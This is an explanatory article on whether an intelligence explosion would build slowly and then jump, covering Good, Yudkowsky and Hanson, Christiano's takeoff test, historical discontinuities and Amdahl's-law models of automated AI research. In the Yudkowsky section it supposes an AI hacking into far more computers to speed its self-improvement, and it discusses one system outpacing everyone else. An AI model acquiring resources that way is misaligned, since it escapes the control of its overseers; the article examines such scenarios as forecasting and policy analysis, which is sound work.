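# Would an intelligence explosion build up slowly and then jump, and could scenario planning keep pace?

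## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is claimed about its timing?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems that improve AI compress years of AI progress into months or less. In the proposed feedback loop, people build an AI system that can do some AI research, that research produces a better system, and the better system takes over more of the research. No such explosion has happened yet. Researchers disagree about whether one will, and those who expect one disagree about how much notice the world would get. "Takeoff" is their name for the whole transition from AI progress driven by people, to AI progress driven by AI, to systems far beyond human ability.

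### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop this condition. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2027, quotes Good at the start of the chapter *From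 AGI to Superintelligence* but ends the quotation just before the condition.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the phrase. The timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to soon surpass human powers, and to a 1959 paper by Good. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) then described the process in stages. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of a baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive", Good meant progress far faster than any before it in any science, with giant strides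 in medicine every month.

B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He therefore thought the step from human-level intelligence to far beyond it was small. He considered it probable, but did not prove, that machine intelligence has no ceiling near the human level.

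Good's argument is incomplete as an argument about timing. A better designer can produce a better design, but his reasoning doesn't establish how long each design takes, how much better the next machine is, or how far the work depends on things other than thought, such as materials and experiments. The editor of the 1962 volume noted that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Good's own dates were wrong, which is a reason to doubt his sense of the schedule but doesn't affect the case for the mechanism. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

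### Recursive self-improvement today

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any person, but the modern version starts earlier, with systems that do part of the work of building AI. A company makes a new AI model in a training run, in which many chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months to improve its outputs. Developing the model also takes a lot of ordinary work, including writing and fixing code, preparing data, testing changes on small models, reading the results, and refining the finished model.

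AI systems now do a good part of AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, describes the division of labour in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

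Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. This is already under way. AISI reserves the term for full automation of the process, with no human intervention, which has not happened. People often talk past one another because they use the term in these two senses. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Specialists also disagree about how far the process will go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on this question in July 2025, and its report *When AI Builds AI* (2026) sets out the participants' disagreements and the assumptions behind them.

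If the loop begins with systems that do a small part of the research, it starts weak and can strengthen over years before anything like Good's explosion appears. Good partly anticipated this, writing that until the ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three ways that better AI can lead to even better AI. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

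In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips, which train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the raw materials and building and operating the factories. The extra chips are used to train and run more and better AI, which designs better robots.

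Most accounts of an intelligence explosion put software first, and Forethought gives several reasons. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data to automate it and have direct access to their own workflows. Chip design is largely virtual too, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI, and the experiments need physical equipment. Chip production needs advanced robotics, where progress has been slow.

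Software also has the shortest delay. The authors estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and refining a finished model takes much less. New chip technology takes many months to pass through the factories and into a stock of printed chips, and a new factory takes years to build. These delays are one reason not to expect an explosion overnight. Each cycle of a feedback loop takes time however clever the AI is, although AI might shorten the delays.

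A loop can also be too weak to sustain itself, in which case automation gives a one-off boost and progress then slows again. In March 2025 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at roughly 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. They called these numbers very rough. The estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall odds are lower.

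They built three scenarios from these pieces. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are too weak to drive the explosion on their own, so it has to wait for robots and factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until AI capacity doubles in months or less. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves roughly a thousandfold and then reaches its limits, and growth resumes later through the slower hardware loops. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, within months at first, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress can slow. All three end with extremely fast progress, but how suddenly it comes depends mostly on the software loop.

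### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Arguments about takeoff distinguish three kinds of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its percentage rate is constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time. The table starts each kind at 1. The linear column gains 1 a year, and the exponential column doubles every year. The super-exponential column grows by 25% in the first year, and that rate doubles every year, to 50% in the second and 100% in the third. The numbers are invented to show the shape of each kind of growth.

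| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 56 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 506 |

For three years the super-exponential column is the lowest of the three, so an observer in year 3 who looked only at levels would see little to worry about. Two years later it has passed the other two, without any step or break in its growth. The same curve can therefore be both "slow" and "super-exponential". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines a slow takeoff as continuous and observable progress, which may still be super-exponential.

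AI progress is already exponential on many measures, so its pace can be measured in doublings per year. Effective compute combines the computing power used for AI with the efficiency of the software. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, which is a little over three doublings. At five times that pace, it would double about every three weeks and grow 100,000-fold in a year.

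Measured this way, the pace in the super-exponential column rises about tenfold between the first year and the sixth, but it never doubles from one year to the next. Showing that AI progress is super-exponential is therefore not enough to show that it will speed up several-fold within a year, which would require the rate to climb much more steeply than it does in the table. The rate may also stop climbing. Passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, an example that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses in its scenarios for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The OECD describes four classes of scenario for 2030, one of which is a stall in AI progress, and calls all four plausible.

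### The claim in three parts

The view at issue here joins a forecast about AI to a judgement about institutions. It has three parts:

- **Build-up.** For some years AI speeds up AI research by a modest and slowly rising factor.
- **Jump.** The pace of AI progress then rises several-fold within twelve months.
- **Planning too slow.** People who plan by writing scenarios and giving them probabilities cannot revise their plans and act on them in the time that the jump allows.

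Any of these claims can be true without the others. A build-up can last for decades without ending in a jump if each gain in AI makes the next one harder to find. A jump can also follow a very short build-up. Planning can fail without any jump, because a law that takes three years to pass can come too late even for a technology that improves at a constant exponential rate. And governments might cope with a sudden jump if they had decided in advance what to do.

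Many researchers who expect a jump say little about scenario planning, and most professional scenario planners do not commit to predicting a jump.

In the most prominent recent statement, from 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research and development could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, a news report on the paper. They argue that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, whereas companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions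 more researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again.

Chan and colleagues clearly state that a jump is possible, but they don't predict one. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles they concede: limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Their account of the build-up is less reassuring than the phrase "years of gradual change" suggests. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If that figure means what it appears to mean, part of the build-up has been quick.

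Other writers divide the forecast into separate claims. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the belief that AI will soon do all AI research from the belief that progress will keep accelerating once it does. Evidence published in November by the independent evaluator METR moved him strongly towards the first belief and moderately towards the second. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of change from its speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for years the best-known advocate of a slow, continuous takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Informed sceptics include the futurist Ramez Naam, who argues against the forecast in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

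Some sources partly support the charge that planning is too slow. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," Chan and colleagues write, but they conclude that governments should prepare now, which assumes planning can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some opportunities to act close early, so some of the work has to be done beforehand. AISI warns that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure what AI systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

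Among planners, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, comes closest to making this charge. It writes that the rapid feedback loops of AI-assisted research complicate long-range scenario planning and traditional foresight tools, but it still produced scenarios, using a blend of methods. The UK government also produced scenarios, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes one called "Take-Off". Planners can therefore include a jump in their scenarios, but it is disputed whether they could recognise one in progress and respond before it was over.

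## Can progress be continuous and still be sudden?

Progress can be continuous and still be sudden, because a curve with no breaks in it can be very steep. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep. The post discusses Davidson's forecast of a kind of takeoff that some people had been calling "slow". He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

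Calling an intelligence explosion "slow" or "fast" mixes up three questions: whether capability rises continuously or leaps from one level to another, how long the steep part lasts, and how much the world notices before the steep part begins. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

People use "fast" and "slow" very differently, even when they are describing only duration. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days". Luuk counts a takeoff that takes months to years as slow. By that standard a twelve-month jump is slow, although many governments pass only one budget in that time.

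### Yudkowsky's case for a very rapid rise

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky started from compound interest. A bond produces linear growth (y = m·t) if its owner spends the payments, and exponential growth (dy/dt = m·y) if the owner reinvests them.

Yudkowsky applied this to research. Technology already improves roughly exponentially, even though the human brains that improve it stay the same. He expected that once AI was improving itself, growth would either peter out quickly or become much steeper than exponential. A middle course, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole", would require diminishing returns to offset the feedback almost exactly, and he thought this unlikely.

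He also gave reasons to expect leaps that do not depend on this feedback:

- Human and chimpanzee brains have similar anatomy but very different abilities. He took this as a light suggestion that intelligence has a threshold, beyond which a few last changes make a large difference.
- An AI might suddenly get hold of far more computers, by hacking or renting them. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve itself only ten times as fast, that would be a large speed-up.
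- Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, whereas the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Once someone found the right algorithms, thought could run at computer speed.
- An AI that understood AI theory as well as human researchers do could redesign itself completely. This was the point at which he expected the real explosion.

Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the trajectory, because there were so many possible leaps and bottlenecks. But he did predict how long it would take, writing in a 2008 line that Luuk quotes that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" after a critical point.

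In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

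In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both curves are smooth exponentials, but fourteen doublings, a rise of about 16,000-fold, take 28 minutes at the first rate and 1.4 seconds at the second. Yudkowsky did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and it isn't evidence about AI, but it shows that the smoothness of a curve doesn't determine how much time people have to react.

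Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In the "fizzle", returns are too low and self-improvement dies out. In the "combustion", AI does a small but growing share of the world economy's thinking, and economic growth gradually rises to a higher rate. In the "explosion", one system reinvests its gains so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. He attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed this. In the combustion scenario, world output ends up doubling every one to twelve months, so even the gradualist side of the debate expected growth that most people would call explosive.

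### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected mainly to Yudkowsky's method. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar matters, where data is plentiful, before applying them to the distant future. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He preferred economic growth theory, in which hundreds of researchers have spent decades checking models against one another and against data. He had used one of the simplest of these models to study an economy with computer-based workers.

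Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's model left out the main issue, which was minds that think faster than humans. He asked whether chips would have improved at the same pace since 1970 if the researchers had been running on computers and each new generation of chips had made them think faster. Hanson replied that growth models normally use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours and how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that these are not interchangeable, because in software projects a hundred times as many people achieve much less than the original team working a hundred times as long.

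They also disagreed about who would benefit. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry did. Hanson wrote in his account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that one team was quite unlikely to find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Even if Hanson is right, growth could still be sudden if many companies and countries sped up together.

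Hanson's demand for tested theories is reasonable, but it can't settle the question, because no economy has yet had researchers that improve themselves. The keyhole argument is also limited, since it applies only to an AI that improves itself without human help. While people still do much of the research, the feedback loop is only partly closed, and moderate growth doesn't require an unlikely balance of forces. So the argument doesn't rule out several years of build-up before the steep rise.

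### Christiano's test

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and proposed a test. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because people can usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one. A somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact, so weaker systems should transform the world before the powerful one arrives. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception. He thought the comparison between chimpanzees and humans was weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every AI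 system useful. He also expected AI that improves itself slowly to come before AI that improves itself quickly. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

"Slow" in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The test sets no limit on what happens after the four-year doubling. The table shows an invented world economy that starts at 100.

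| Year | Growth in the year | Output at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 113 |
| 3 | 20% | 136 |
| 4 | 25% | 170 |
| 5 | 30% | 221 |
| 6 | 40% | 309 |
| 7 | 300% | 1,237 |

Output more than doubles in the four years from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5, before any one-year doubling begins, so this takeoff passes the test for "slow". But in year 7 output quadruples. Measured in doublings per year, growth is four times as fast as in year 6, so a "slow" takeoff can contain a jump.

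The opposite can happen as well. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If AI accounts for 0.1% of output and triples every year while the rest grows by 3%, total growth stays below 5% for the first three years and then climbs to 129% in the eighth. The AI part grows at the same percentage rate throughout, but it barely affects world output until near the end.

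On a strict reading, the four-year doubling must be over before the one-year doubling starts. The example passes as "slow" by about two months. If the AI part quadruples every year instead of tripling, the example fails, even though AI's own growth is still steady. A commenter on the same post expected some measures of output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how much value is placed on AI research compared with other intellectual work.

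Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, looked for earlier cases in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The period after 1300 nearly qualified. Output doubled in the next 300 years, and it had not doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1300. Kokotajlo did not count the case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200, before falling. The test can therefore come close to indicating a fast takeoff simply because output declined beforehand.

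### How often have past technologies leapt?

If Christiano is right that worse versions usually come first, leaps should be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for leaps in 38 trends from 21 case studies, including ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

The researchers measured each leap in years by extending the earlier trend and calculating how many years early the new result arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted any discontinuity of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the leap to stand out, and called the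 clear cases robust.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. The average trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity.

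Leaps are uncommon but do happen. They are probably rarer than the figures suggest, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, and AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Only two of the trends concern AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and errors in recognising images from 2010 to 2012. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Two trends are a very small sample, and none of the 38 concerns a technology that researched its own successor, the feature that is supposed to make AI different.

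The discontinuities that the study looked for also differ from the jump that people forecast for AI. A discontinuity is a break in the level a technology has reached, whereas the forecast jump is a change in how fast it improves. For example, around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, progress in the land speed record rose about ninety-fold, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. But the new records followed one another so closely that none was even ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records, so none counted as a discontinuity.

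The number of trends whose growth rate changed sharply is more relevant to forecasting a jump. In a quick check, Grace found such changes in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Some of the changes would be far too slow to count as a jump. After the invention of printing, for instance, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

The choice of trend line matters too. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been following a steeper, super-exponential curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve would have reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

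### The shape depends on the measure

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how researchers measure it. His example is chess programs, whose Elo rating, the standard score for players' strength, has risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 40 points every year is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

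Reliability is another of Ord's examples. An AI system that succeeds at 90% of its tasks fails once in every 10 on average. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. The last column of the table shows the chance that the system completes 100 tasks without a failure, if failures are independent.

| Success rate | Tasks per failure | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
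| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% |

Suppose the system's success rate takes a year to rise from 90% to 99%, and then three months to reach 99.9%. The rate of increase falls from 9 percentage points a year to 3.6, so progress seems to have slowed by more than half. But the number of tasks per failure grows tenfold in both periods, so by that measure progress seems to be four times as fast. A user with 100-step jobs would find the system useless at the start, unreliable after a year and mostly dependable three months later.

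Anyone who forecasts that AI progress will speed up several-fold therefore has to name the measure. If the system stopped failing, the number of tasks per failure would become infinite, while the success rate would only reach 100%. Ord notes that the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. The time horizon could become infinite even if the system were still less intelligent than a person in some respects.

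Continuity depends less on the choice of measure than steepness does. Stretching or squeezing a graph's vertical scale changes the steepness of an unbroken curve but does not break it. A measure with a threshold can create a break, which is how Grace explains the first transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when they flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners a few years later. These gains did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, so years of steady improvement entered the record at once.

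### The view from outside

AI companies can create the same effect by keeping their strongest models to themselves. A company can follow the improvement of its own models closely, while everyone else sees only what it releases.

Progress can be continuous inside an AI company and still look sudden to the public, which sees only the models the company releases. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in capability once a year, on some agreed measure, and the company releases its current best model every six months. Each release is then 1.4 times as capable as the one before. If AI speeds up the research until capability doubles five times a year, each release on the same schedule is 5.7 times as capable as the last. If the company waits a full year between releases, the next one is 32 times as capable.

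Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would allow larger gains from one release to the next, and would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. This makes Christiano's argument less reassuring. Weaker systems may well come first, but the world learns from them only if companies release them. A company that used them mainly for its own research could go through the whole build-up with little effect on world output, so Christiano's test would not detect it.

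A jump would make rivals' public models a poorer guide for outsiders trying to judge the leading company. If capability doubles once a year, a rival three months behind has a model 84% as capable as the leader's, but that falls to 42% if capability doubles five times a year. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen this gap.

Someone following the right trend can sometimes predict a sudden jump. Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so an observer who tracked both could plausibly have predicted that intercontinental missiles would suddenly cut the time it took to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic. For AI, the trend to follow is the performance of the companies' internal models, which outsiders can track only if the companies let them.

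## Why might automating AI research speed it up little at first and greatly later?

The simplest reason to expect a slow build-up and then a jump is that the work people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. If AI takes over half of the work and does it 30 times as fast, that half takes 1.7 hours instead of 50. People still need 50 hours for the other half, so the project takes 51.7 hours and research is only 1.9 times as fast.

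The general formula is

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

where S is the speed-up, f is the automated share (the fraction of the research work, measured by the time people would need for it, that AI does), and s is how many times faster than people AI does that share. With s = 30, the speed-up is 1.9 at an automated share of 50%, 7.7 at 90%, 23 at 99% and 30 at 100%. The last tenth of the work adds more than three times as much as the first nine tenths.

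Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors when some of its steps can't run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, treating the parts of a task that need new human thinking as the steps that can't run in parallel. If agents can do a share f of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f), however many agents work at once. That limit is 2 times when agents can do 50% of the work and 10 times when they can do 90%.

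Making the AI faster therefore achieves little early on. When 50% of the work is automated, raising s from 30 to 300 increases the overall speed-up from 1.94 to 1.99. When 99% is automated, it increases the speed-up from 23 to 75.

### A year-by-year example

In the table, which uses invented numbers, AI takes over another tenth of the research work every year and always does its share 30 times as fast as people would.

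| Year | Automated share | Hours for a 100-hour project | Speed-up | Rise over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 10% | 90.3 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 80.7 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 71.0 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 40% | 61.3 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 5 | 50% | 51.7 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 6 | 60% | 42.0 | 2.4 | 23% |
| 7 | 70% | 32.3 | 3.1 | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 22.7 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 9 | 90% | 13.0 | 7.7 | 74% |
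| 10 | 100% | 3.3 | 30 | 290% |

Each year saves another 9.7 hours, out of 100 in the first year but out of only the 13 that remain in the last. The speed-up therefore takes five years to double and then almost quadruples in the tenth year.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that, across the whole economy, automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so anyone who thinks full automation is possible will find it hard to describe a path without explosive growth. If some tasks can never be automated, the same reasoning suggests that growth won't be explosive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by Aghion and colleagues, who found that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve limit growth.

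Even in the example, research speeds up a good deal before the last year. It is already more than four times as fast when people still do a fifth of the work. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that research might speed up substantially before full automation.

The table also leaves out the feedback loop, because it assumes the automated share rises on a fixed schedule. If faster research brings the next AI system sooner, each step takes less time than the last. Suppose each ten-point step takes a year at the original pace of research, and proportionally less as research speeds up. Full automation then arrives after about 5.7 years instead of ten. The first half of the work takes four years to automate and the second half 1.6 years. In the last twelve months, the speed-up rises from 2.5 to 30. This version favors the forecast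 of a jump, since it assumes every step is equally hard and ignores other limits, such as scarce chips for experiments.

### If the list of tasks changes

*Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that the formula describes the time needed for a fixed list of tasks, with a fixed split between the work that gets faster and the work that doesn't. In real research, both the tasks and the split can change.

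People use AI for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In Anthropic's survey of its engineers and researchers, such tasks made up 27% of the work they did with its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its progress in automating AI development, gives an example. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

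Extra tasks like these inflate the automated share. If AI does half of the original 100 hours and another 100 hours of extra tasks, it does 75% of all the work. The formula then gives a speed-up of 3.6, although the original project is still only 1.9 times as fast. But the extra work may also have value. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law from computer science. Gustafson's law holds that people can use more processors to do more work in the same time. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments may learn things it would never have learned from the original tasks, so progress can be faster than the formula implies.

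AI's work may also partly make up for a shortage of human work. A researcher with poor judgement about which of 20 ideas to test could have AI test all 20. The elasticity of substitution measures how far this is possible. At zero, extra work on the automated tasks can't make up for any shortage of human work, and the higher the number, the more it can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for AI research, within a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from a model of AI automation in the wider economy, so it is a weak guide to what happens inside an AI company.

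Tadepalli also gives a reason not to set the number too high. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard growth models imply that some number would, because they treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for one strong one. The same doubt applies to millions of copies of an AI system that lacks an essential skill.

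Companies can also skip some human tasks altogether. When 90% of the work is automated, people spend 10 of the 13 hours that the project still takes. If the company drops half of that human work, perhaps by no longer checking some of the results, the speed-up immediately rises from 7.7 to 12.5, but errors may get through.

New human tasks have the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that as its engineers produced more code with AI, human review became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Suppose people spend an hour checking AI's output for every ten hours of human work it replaces. Fully automating the original tasks then makes research only 7.5 times as fast, because replacing 100 hours of work still leaves 10 hours of checking. The rest of the jump comes only when AI takes over the checking too.

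The table compares the original example with two of these changes. The third column uses Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of 0.61 and AI labour equal to 29 times the human workforce, so that full automation again gives a speed-up of 30.

| Automated share | Fixed list of tasks | AI's work partly replaces human work | People check AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
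| 80% | 4.4 | 19 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 7.5 |

With a fixed list, the speed-up almost quadruples in the last step. It rises by only 65% if people check the results, and by only 10% if AI can partly replace human work, because most of the gain has then come earlier. So the sudden finish in the year-by-year example depends heavily on these assumptions. But if faster research also shortens the steps, the speed-up still rises about tenfold in the last twelve months when AI can partly replace human work, and threefold when people check the results. The case for a jump therefore depends more on the strength of the feedback than on the formula.

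Whether the speed-up starts slowly and leaps later also depends on how the automated share grows, and equal yearly steps are only a convenient assumption. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon (the length of task that an AI system completes half the time) automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Starting from zero, the share would go to 60%, 84%, 94% and 97%. With s = 30, the speed-up would go to 2.4, 5.3, 10 and 17, so the largest proportional gain would come first. A slow start and late leap would occur only if the doublings themselves got faster.

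METR's time horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023, which would put the first three of those steps within 13 months, a jump with hardly any build-up. However, Tadepalli's estimate is uncertain. It comes from 96 software and research tasks, applies only above a minimum task length, and could be anywhere from about 30% to 73% per doubling. It may not hold for work that has no set length or correct answer, such as choosing which problem to study.

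### How long would the transition take?

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) separates two questions that the formula combines: how long the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, and how much faster progress is at the end of it. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

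Forethought defines the transition by elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more human researchers would speed up AI progress by 0.5%, the elasticity of human labour is 0.5. The transition begins when the elasticity of AI labour passes one tenth of that of human labour, and ends when it passes nine tenths. Forethought says both thresholds are arbitrary.

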